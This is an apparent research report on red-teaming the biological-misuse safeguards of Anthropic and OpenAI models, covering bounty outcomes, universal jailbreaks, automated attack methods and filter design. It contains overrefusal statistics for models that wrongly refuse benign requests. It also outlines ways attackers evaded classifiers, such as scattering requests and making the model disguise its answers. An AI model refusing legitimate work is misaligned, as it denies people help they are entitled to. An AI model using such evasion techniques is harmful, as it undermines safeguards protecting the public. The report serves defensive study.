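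### Why only the demo produced a universal jailbreak

Part of the difference may be luck. If participants in both tests were equally skilled and needed 3,700 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, they would find none in about 44% of 3,000-hour tests. Finding one universal jailbreak rather than none is therefore weak evidence that the prototype was harder to jailbreak.

The tests also differed in ways that probably made the demo easier to break. The demo's filters were much less strict, so they blocked fewer harmless requests but probably fewer attacks too. Participants had to get eight answers instead of ten, and all eight were on one subject. The demo was also open to everyone, so it may have drawn people with methods that the invited group had not tried.

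Participants in the demo also got faster feedback. An automated grader checked whether an answer was detailed enough, and they could run it again, while participants in 2024 could usually resubmit only once. Demo participants could also work through the questions one level at a time. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

Anthropic instead compares the demo with a real attack. A real attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the demo so that people could study a fixed target, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and update the filters. Both differences made the demo easier than a real attack. But the participants were working for at most $20,000 over one week, and a determined attacker could spend longer.

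Later rounds produced more full successes, including the four attacks on an older version of the filters that answered all eight questions.

### Three outside teams attack ChatGPT agent

Outside teams attacked ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards before OpenAI released the product and opened its first biology bounty. OpenAI published much more about those teams' results than about the bounty's.

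One team had 16 experienced red-teamers, each with a doctorate relevant to biosafety. They used an early version of the product, with its refusal training and early filters in place. Each person chose a rubric based on OpenAI's biological threat model and tried to score as highly as possible on it. A subject expert helped with the marking.

The red-teamers sent in 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and claimed as successes. They also flagged 69 that they thought were safe but worth checking, including 25 overrefusals. Of the 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

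At least 94 of the 110 submissions that a biosafety specialist considered unsafe fell below OpenAI's thresholds. The specialists may have flagged answers that would not help an attacker much, or the thresholds may have been too high. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy can conflict with expert judgement because experts do not fully agree on dual-use work.

OpenAI reviewed the 16 high-scoring submissions before release. In each case it either fixed the weakness or decided that its policy allowed the answer. It doesn't say how many cases it handled each way, or whether any of the 16 was a universal jailbreak, which was the campaign's focus.

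FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let attacks through some layers of protection but not all. FAR.AI considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so a failure in that monitoring could weaken the whole system.

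The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the most success, finding seven universal attacks over four rounds that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. It began by testing o3, an older OpenAI model with earlier safeguards, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. OpenAI gave AISI the text of its policies and let it read the monitoring models' reasoning, neither of which an ordinary attacker could see. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses behind all seven attacks and would give AISI the updated system to test again.

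AISI's results look worse for OpenAI than the other two teams' results, but they don't show which team was most skilled. AISI could see more of the safeguards and attacked some earlier versions of them. It also counted universal attacks, while OpenAI counted the specialists' submissions by their rubric scores. FAR.AI had only 40 hours.

### Novices and account bans

OpenAI also tested whether people without biology training could get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. It recruited contractors with backgrounds in other sciences and technical fields, and each took two one-hour written quizzes about producing biological agents. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other.

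On the first biological agent, people with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% and those without it averaged 44.7%. On the second, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large benefit, defined as 0.6 standard deviations. The results are fairly good evidence against a benefit that large, but the study could have missed a smaller one. The quizzes tested written knowledge under time pressure, so they provide little evidence about weeks of laboratory work.

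OpenAI also used the red-team campaign to test its account enforcement. For two days, it sent the red-teamers' conversations through its normal review process. That process queued every red-teamer active in that period for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. A real attacker behaving the same way would probably have lost access too. But a careful attacker, who has more reason to hide than an authorised tester, might send fewer suspicious requests or spread them over several accounts.

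### Government testing of GPT-5 and Claude

AISI's work with OpenAI continued through the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI could test unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and helpful-only models. OpenAI also disabled account bans during the tests and switched off selected protections so that AISI could examine one part of the system at a time. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI attacked each improved version.

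From May to August, AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. This total isn't directly comparable with the seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, because it also covers GPT-5 and includes faults in how OpenAI had configured its products, which are not necessarily universal jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reports concerned GPT-5 alone.

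According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger over these months. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal attacks on the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many moderation flags. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably lose their account before finishing the attack.

That is encouraging but incomplete evidence for account enforcement. OpenAI did not publish the number of flags, and AISI worked with bans switched off, so the test did not show whether enforcement would have stopped the institute in time. An outsider without the institute's information would probably have needed more attempts and triggered more flags.

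OpenAI reports more than 5,000 further hours of biological safeguard testing across three campaigns. That is more than the estimated effort in either of Anthropic's early tests, but hours don't measure the testers' skill or what they found.

Anthropic has worked with the same institute and with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that each body evaluated several versions of the company's safeguards and that their findings helped it improve its protection against misuse.

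### How much effort does a biological jailbreak take?

In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer requests related to biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find one for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

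AISI attributes this kind of progress to stronger refusal training, extra monitoring and faster repairs. But it compared only two systems, and it doesn't name them. If they came from different developers, the difference may show that one protected its model better than the other, not that either improved. The 7-hour attack also required a new method, while the 10-minute one used a weakness that was already public, so its time partly depends on other people's earlier work.

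AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours, unless they obtained a jailbreak that an expert had already found.

The seven hours also can't be compared directly with the 3,700 hours that participants spent on Anthropic's demo. AISI's team consists of specialists who regularly work on these attacks, while the demo's total includes hundreds of people, many of whom probably had little experience. The standards for success also differed, since AISI looked for a high rate of compliance with harmful requests and Anthropic required detailed answers to all eight questions.

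AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It reports that these attacks reliably extract forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with a request in the two-system comparison may not indicate real risk, because compliance doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

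Biology is among the best-protected subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's results, Davies said that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Protection can be uneven even within one subject, and AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A challenge with a few fixed questions could easily miss such gaps.

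These differences seem to depend more on how much work developers put into safeguards than on how capable their models are. AISI analysed data from a public competition covering a range of harmful requests and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The competition was not specific to biology, but the result suggests that greater capability alone is unlikely to make models resistant.

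Automation could make expert hours a less useful measure. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which AISI published in February 2026, describes a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks. The only information the method gets about the system is whether it blocked a request. The method succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and it got past OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 without starting from an attack written by a person. AISI believes no automated attack had done either before.

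AISI's result weakens the argument that biological jailbreaks will keep getting harder to find. If software can find them, an attacker may need money and computing power instead of many hours of skilled work. But AISI reports beating only one layer of OpenAI's protection. An automated search that repeatedly triggers a filter would probably also get the attacker's accounts banned, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them.

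AISI says the Anthropic system it beat was the one that had faced 3,700 hours of human attacks, one of which fully succeeded. That description matches the February 2025 demo. Anthropic has since developed a successor, which *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes as more robust and less likely to refuse legitimate requests. AISI's attack on the older system doesn't show how well the successor would resist the same attack.

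Between that announcement and late October 2026, AISI published no blog post whose title mentioned jailbreaks for biological misuse. Its posts on specific OpenAI and Anthropic models in that period were mostly about cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI agents. AISI may have continued its biological work privately, but its most recent public measurements of effort are for models from 2025.

### Fewer biological results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

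Four private organisations spent more than a month testing GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity before its release in July 2026. OpenAI gave them unusually good access, letting them read the monitoring model's reasoning and see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch.

OpenAI doesn't say in the system card how many findings there were, how serious they were, or which concerned biology. The statement shows that the testers found something and that OpenAI responded, but little about how strong the biological safeguards were when testing began.

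OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. The model's system card includes no biological result from AISI. AISI may have found no biological jailbreak, may not have looked for one, or may have found one that OpenAI left out. The cybersecurity result doesn't show which, because the model has different policies and training for the two subjects.

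OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It judged the best attack by its success on cybersecurity tasks, and the card contains no equivalent result for biology.

OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. To qualify, an attack had to unlock forbidden help and leave the model competent enough to be useful. OpenAI explains how it measured this only for cybersecurity. The result looks better than GPT-5.6's, but a less serious biological jailbreak could have fallen short of the criteria and been left out of the results.

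The testers may also have seen less of the system. OpenAI's description of their grey-box access no longer mentions the monitor's reasoning. If the testers couldn't read that reasoning, a jailbreak would have been harder to find even with identical safeguards.

SecureBio obtained a more specific result for biology by testing how Astra's safeguards respond to a set of harmful and benign requests. The test does not measure how well the safeguards withstand attackers who keep changing their approach.

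| Requests in SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests answered | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra's safeguards let through about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, half the rate for Sol, but they also refused nearly five times as many benign requests as Sol's did. SecureBio had noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers that got through varied considerably in risk, so a request that got through did not necessarily produce dangerous help.

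Astra's results also don't automatically apply to the cheaper models in its family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These followed on 22 September with the safeguards OpenAI had designed for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. With filters off, Sol resisted 81.3% of the fixed set of severe biological attacks and Luna 73.0%, compared with 98.2% for Astra. An attacker who got past the filters would therefore have a much better chance of succeeding with either cheaper model.

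### How other developers' models compare

An attacker who can't break a well-protected model can try another company's. FAR.AI examined this possibility in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) by running the same attacks on four leading models. It built software that combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

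FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. This is a less strict standard than OpenAI's, because answers to four of five questions would be enough. FAR.AI then estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak with its software.

FAR.AI jailbroke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. An attack on Grok that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000. The announcement gives no separate cost for biology, so the gap between the models could be larger or smaller in that domain.

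The costs are based on an attacker with little skill. FAR.AI warns that experts could find many more attacks, and AISI's results support this. FAR.AI reported no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the same month OpenAI disclosed that AISI had repeatedly found such jailbreaks for cybersecurity. AISI had expert testers and could see how the safeguards worked internally, while FAR.AI relied mainly on recombining known techniques and held some attacks back.

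The leaderboard is still useful evidence about the wider risk. Anthropic and OpenAI can make their own models expensive to break, but this protects the public less if another model gives similar help for $58. Whether the help is similar depends largely on how capable the other model is, which FAR.AI's costs don't measure.

### Full, partial and undisclosed outcomes

The record is least complete for OpenAI's bounties. Testing in the GPT-5.5 round alone ran for three months, from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).

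In the table, a full success is a jailbreak that met the exercise's own standard for a universal attack or got the model to answer every question in the set. A dash means there is nothing to report in that column.

| Exercise | Full successes | Partial successes | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype, 2024 | None | Nine reports with half-detailed answers to more than six of ten questions | – |
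| Anthropic's demo on chemical weapons, 2025 | One universal jailbreak | One borderline jailbreak; two full passes without a universal jailbreak | – |
| Anthropic's later rounds, older filters | Four attacks that answered all eight questions | Nine attacks that answered six or seven | – |
| ChatGPT agent, 16 biosafety specialists | None reported | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk thresholds | Whether any of the 16 was universal |
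| ChatGPT agent, FAR.AI | None reported | Three partial vulnerabilities | – |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, AISI | At least seven universal attacks | Other weaknesses among more than a dozen reports | How many reports concerned GPT-5 |
| Two leading systems, AISI | A universal jailbreak of each | – | The systems' names |
| Automated attack, AISI, 2026 | Universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older filters | Success against one GPT-5 filter | – |
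| GPT-5.6, four private organisations | Not stated | Not stated | Number, severity and subject of the findings |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity | – | Any biological result |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations | None that met OpenAI's criteria | Not stated | How the criteria applied to biology |
| Four leading models, FAR.AI, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; none of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – |
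| OpenAI's four biology bounties | Not stated | Not stated | All outcomes |

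## How do findings change what the model refuses?

A finding changes what a model refuses when the developer trains the model on examples made from it. OpenAI's results suggest that this training can make a model much harder to jailbreak. But each recent gain in its models' biological safety scores has come with more refusals of harmless requests. Outsiders can see these overall changes, but they can't trace a particular bounty submission to a change in a specific model.

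### From one jailbreak to many training examples

A model trained on a single jailbreak might learn to reject only that exact wording. The developer therefore has to work out why the attack succeeded and produce many variations of it, varying both the dangerous question and the way it is disguised. Language models can do much of this work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes an early method in which one model generated kinds of forbidden advice, such as how to steal a car, and OpenAI trained a second model to trick ChatGPT into giving it. OpenAI designed the method to produce varied attacks as well as successful ones.

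Each example also needs a good answer for the model to learn from. If the request is openly malicious, the answer is a refusal. Dual-use requests are harder, because a general explanation may be harmless while a detailed one is dangerous. For these cases, OpenAI adopted safe-completion training in GPT-5, a method presented in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The paper explains that ordinary refusal training makes a model's behaviour brittle because it teaches the model to judge the intent behind a prompt. Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead, and teaches the model to be as helpful as it can without including forbidden content.

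This should also help against jailbreaks, because a useful answer to a disguised request still has to contain the same dangerous detail. The paper reports that the method made answers to dual-use prompts safer, and safety on openly malicious prompts stayed about the same.

The developer also needs harmless requests that closely resemble the dangerous ones. Without them, the model may learn a crude rule, such as refusing anything that mentions a certain virus. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them, found evidence of such rules. Refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology, so a routine task with suspicious keywords could trigger a refusal while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file went unnoticed. OpenAI's accounts of its biology training don't explain how it creates these harmless requests.

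After retraining the model, the developer tests it on attacks left out of the training data. If the model resists only the attacks it trained on, it has memorised examples rather than learned what they have in common.

The process takes time, so a late finding may not affect the model's own refusals before release. Private red-teamers gained access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 9 July. OpenAI used their findings to improve its policies and system-level safeguards during those weeks, but doesn't mention retraining the model in response. Developers probably respond to a weakness found this late by changing the filters first and the model's training later.

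### How OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on biology

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on three kinds of biological examples: data from real use, synthetic data, and a semi-synthetic mixture. It doesn't define the mixture for biology, but for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity training, it created semi-synthetic tasks from records of real use. It based some of the biological examples on threat scenarios chosen to cover many dangerous agents and high-risk kinds of laboratory work.

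Each kind of data probably makes up for a weakness in the others. Real conversations show how people phrase their questions, but very few are likely to involve a serious attempt to make a weapon. Synthetic examples can cover rare dangers, though they may not sound like real users' questions.

OpenAI also added examples where earlier models had performed badly, both at refusing dangerous requests and at answering harmless ones. OpenAI doesn't say which weaknesses it targeted or how it found them, but red-team findings would be an obvious source.

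People with biological training help check the results. In 2025, OpenAI said that trainers with master's degrees or doctorates in biology helped create and validate its evaluation data. It also paired biologists with experienced jailbreakers for its most sophisticated red teaming.

### Why the model and the filters train separately

OpenAI keeps the two kinds of training apart so that the model and the filters are less likely to fail on the same requests. Suppose the model wrongly answers 5% of dangerous requests and the filters miss 5%. Both fail on only 0.25% of dangerous requests if their failures are independent, but on 5% if they always fail on the same ones.

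In SecureBio's DNA-order test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the filters made up for an early model's weak refusals in this way.

Training the two layers separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. OpenAI bases both on its own understanding of biological threats, so both could miss a danger that its experts overlooked. One disguised request could also get past both layers if each relies heavily on wording. The hidden hazards in *BioSecBench-Refusal* suggest that this concern is realistic.

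### What the refusal scores show

OpenAI tests the model's own refusals with the filters off, using prompts from red teaming and real use and synthetic prompts kept out of training. The table combines results OpenAI published in July and September 2026. The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the same in both sets, so the test probably didn't change.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Benign requests not wrongly refused |
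|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.964 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.958 |

Small changes in these scores can mean large changes in the number of errors. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate of unsafe answers to severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, an increase of about a third. Unsafe answers to dual-use requests rose from 7.4% to 8.9%. Wrongful refusals of benign requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, a drop of nearly seven-eighths.

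OpenAI describes a slight regression in safety and a meaningful reduction in overrefusal. It gives no sample sizes or margins of error for this test. If each category had 400 prompts, the two declines in safety could easily be due to chance, but the improvement on benign requests would be too large to be. If each had 4,000, the declines would probably be real too.

The longer record makes a trade-off seem more likely. At each step from GPT-5.2 through GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the benign score moved in the opposite direction to both safety scores. GPT-5.4 was the most extreme case: it gave safer answers than GPT-5.2 but wrongly refused 30.4% of benign requests, twice GPT-5.2's rate.

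The trade-off isn't fixed, however. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so OpenAI must have found a more accurate way to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra gave far fewer unsafe answers but wrongly refused twice as many benign requests (2.2% versus 1.1%).

### Was the GPT-5.6 trade worth making?

How findings change what the model refuses depends partly on how rare dangerous requests are. If 100 of a million biology questions were severe, then at the rates in OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 would answer about four of the severe ones unsafely and wrongly refuse about 83,000 harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol would answer about six unsafely and wrongly refuse about 11,000. OpenAI would be accepting one or two more unsafe answers to avoid some 72,000 wrongful refusals.

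Real rates would differ because the test includes prompts from red teaming and the share of severe requests in this example is invented. But the example shows why a developer might accept slightly weaker refusals, especially when filters also check the answers. A biologist who keeps getting refusals may also move to a competitor's less protected model.

The best argument against accepting more unsafe answers to reduce wrongful refusals is precaution, since an unsafe answer can do far more harm than a wrongful refusal. But OpenAI's test counts unsafe answers without showing how much each would help an attacker, so the scores alone aren't enough to decide whether the trade-off is justified.

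### Changing refusals without retraining

A developer can also switch a model to another boundary it has already learned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra's stricter boundary is available for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI reports a biology safety score of 0.977 at this setting. This score isn't directly comparable with Astra's ordinary 0.970 on dual-use requests, because the stricter boundary covers a wider set of them. OpenAI doesn't say how many more legitimate requests the model refuses at the stricter setting.

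GPT-Rosalind-6, the version of Astra for approved laboratories, has looser limits than Astra but refuses more than its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a biological-risk test, compared with 1.8% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

Adjustable boundaries let a developer respond to a finding without waiting for a new round of training. If a jailbreak exploits borderline requests, OpenAI could apply the stricter setting to suspicious accounts while it works on a lasting fix. This wouldn't help much against an attack that also gets past the stricter setting.

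### Automated attackers

Human red-teamers can find new kinds of attack, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), their exercises take a lot of time and don't produce enough attacks, or enough variety, to train a model. OpenAI therefore built GPT-Red, an AI model that attacks other models, and keeps it for internal use.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which GPT-Red attacks several defender models and all of them train at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improve, attacks that once worked stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied ones. The paper *GPT-Red* (2026) says that OpenAI has used increasingly strong versions of the attacker to train each main model since GPT-5.2, but the company's blog post says this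 began with GPT-5.3.

The published results for GPT-Red concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In test scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. An early version also discovered a new class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that the same class now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This illustrates how developers can train a model on a newly found weakness, although some attacks can still work afterwards.

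A model can look more secure simply because it refuses more requests or has become less capable. OpenAI checked for both and found that GPT-5.6's robustness didn't come from refusing legitimate requests by default and that its general abilities were unaffected.

This method is probably harder to apply to biology than to prompt injection, for two reasons. First, a model that resists a prompt injection can still do what its user asked, so security and helpfulness often go together. But when the user's own question is dangerous, the model has to withhold help, and a small misjudgement can deny a legitimate scientist an answer. Second, success is harder to check. If the grader misjudges how useful a biological answer is, the attacker may learn to produce answers that only look dangerous, and the defender will train on the wrong examples.

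### Did Astra learn the pattern?

OpenAI used GPT-Red and other automated attackers to write biological prompts for its tests of Astra. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The table gives OpenAI's figures for the share of attacks that each model resisted with its filters off, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | High-risk biology | Severe biology |
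|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% (8.3–14.9) | 12.1% (8.8–15.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% (81.8–88.9) | 81.3% (77.0–84.9) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) |

GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of severe requests safely in the refusal test, but resisted only 10.3% of the severe attacks here. The second figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but it shows that a model can score well on refusals and still be very weak at resisting deliberate attacks.

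OpenAI doesn't publish separate scores for the held-out attacker, but the totals let us calculate a minimum. Astra failed on 1.8% of the severe attacks, so even if every failure came from the held-out half, it would still have resisted 96.4% of that half. The same calculation gives at least 94.6% for high-risk biology. Some of what Astra learned therefore carried over to an attacker that wasn't in its training.

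The limit is much less informative for GPT-6 Luna, which failed on 27% of the severe attacks. If all of those failures were in the held-out half, Luna would have resisted only 46% of the attacks in that half. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

If the held-out attacker used methods similar to those of the training attackers, the test was easier than it sounds and Astra's result means less. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so they couldn't exploit weaknesses that are new in Astra. Astra did better than earlier models in OpenAI's multi-message test, which used attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those in training. But OpenAI doesn't give a separate biology result for that test.

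### Keeping old weaknesses closed

Training that improves one behaviour can weaken another, so OpenAI also runs regression tests, which repeat old jailbreaks on a new model. It found no material regressions in Astra. It gives further detail only for cybersecurity, where previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations of known attacks produced no successful exploits on its benchmark. But a search for new techniques found more cybersecurity jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to fix.

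Regression tests show whether old attacks still work, but they are weak evidence about whether new ones will. If OpenAI trained Astra on some of the jailbreaks used in the tests, the model could pass by recognising them.

In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to jailbreaks had declined. OpenAI responded by adjusting how both GPT-6.2 models handle high-risk requests. The passage doesn't specify whether the decline affected requests about biology.

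### What outsiders can't trace

The clearest public case of biological refusals changing during outside testing comes from SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI supplied SecureBio with an updated version that no longer needed its filters to pass the DNA-order test. But SecureBio was a testing partner, not a bounty participant, and the result doesn't show whether OpenAI retrained the model or changed what it refuses in some other way.

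OpenAI's accounts of safety training and red teaming for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't link any bounty submission to a change in training. Some of the prompts in its refusal test came from red teaming, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any came from the bounties. Anthropic's terms let it use submissions in model development, but they don't show that it has trained on any.

Even with full access to the records, OpenAI might struggle to measure the effect of a single submission, because it trains on many examples at once and introduced new robustness methods between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. To isolate one finding, it would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the training data includes examples based on that finding, then test both on the same new attacks and harmless requests.

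## How do findings change the filters around the model?

Filters are the safeguard that a developer can change fastest after a finding. Anthropic can train a new version of a filter in under an hour. The difficulty is catching a few attackers without blocking thousands of biologists, because a change that catches more attackers often blocks more biologists too. Anthropic has published a detailed record of how red-team findings changed its filters. OpenAI explains how its filters work and how much they catch, but the clearest before-and-after result in its GPT-5.6 system card is about cybersecurity.

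### How Anthropic turns written rules into a filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start as a list of rules in plain language, the constitution, which sorts content into forbidden and permitted categories. In the published example on chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic turned such rules into a working filter in five steps:

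1. A helpful-only model wrote questions covering the categories, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model produced further attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including attacks that run over several messages.
4. Anthropic added ordinary harmless questions, which it collected from contractors and not from its users.
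5. It trained language models on the whole collection to separate harmful text from harmless text.

The permitted categories are as important as the forbidden ones, because without them a filter may learn to flag anything about chemistry. The written rules also make the filter easier to fix. If a finding reveals a gap, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

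The 2025 system had two filters. The input filter checked the prompt, and blocked it if it was harmful or if it tried to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to the second filter. The output filter scored the answer as the model wrote it, one token at a time. After *t* tokens, it estimated

p_t = P(the complete answer is harmful | the first *t* tokens)

and stopped the answer as soon as p_t passed a set threshold. Because the score is a prediction about the complete answer, the filter can act before the most dangerous detail appears. Harmless answers can still reach the screen as the model writes them.

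A single high score ends an answer, so a momentary false alarm cuts it off just as a sustained one does. Anthropic accounted for this in training. It first compared every score p_t with the correct label for the complete answer, then gradually switched to comparing the highest score so far, max(p_1, …, p_t), because that score determines whether the user sees the rest.

### From refusing 44% of traffic to a usable filter

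Nobody fully broke the prototype in the 2024 bounty, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because Anthropic had favoured security over usefulness. The bounty therefore showed that the method could stop skilled attackers, but only at a setting too strict for a commercial product.

For the redesign, Anthropic wrote many more permitted categories, made the training examples more varied and built the filters from a smaller, cheaper model. It also reset the two filters' thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on a public collection of multi-message conversations.

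The redesigned filters cut successful automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic measured all three effects with rules that covered only chemical weapons. When it applied the same method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the increase measured for chemical weapons alone. Wider coverage means more false alarms, so developers have a practical reason to keep their filters, and the challenges that test them, narrow. When Anthropic first deployed these filters, on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited them to biological weapons.

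The prompts from the 2024 bounty also helped Anthropic measure what each layer contributed. It replayed a random tenth of them against different versions of the system:

| Version of the system | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| With an input filter added | 2% |
| With input and output filters | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave a sufficiently dangerous answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters. The filters provided most of the protection against these prompts, and refusal training added little.

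Anthropic also tested its next filters on the bounty's most successful attacks. The old prototype blocked 93.1% of a set of attacks that had drawn detailed answers, and the filters Anthropic prepared for Claude Opus 4 blocked 98.3%. This comparison is the most direct public evidence that challenge submissions shape later safeguards, although a filter can get better at blocking old attacks without improving as much against new ones.

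### What the next rounds of red teaming exposed

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the paired filters. Some attacks scattered a forbidden request across harmless-looking material, so the input filter missed it. Others made the model disguise its answer, so the output filter did not flag it. Both relied on each filter checking only half of the conversation.

In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, that addresses this by replacing the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. A disguised answer is much easier to recognise alongside the instruction to disguise it.

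The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so Anthropic split the work into two stages. A smaller model screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The first stage can have a higher false-positive rate because it escalates the conversations it flags instead of refusing them.

Anthropic then replaced the small model with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The main model already produces these activations as it writes, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. In Anthropic's worked example, based on publicly available models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. Anthropic trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not set off an alarm.

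If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On its own, however, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow deployment", which recorded the system's decisions without applying them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% more computation when it protects Claude Opus 4.

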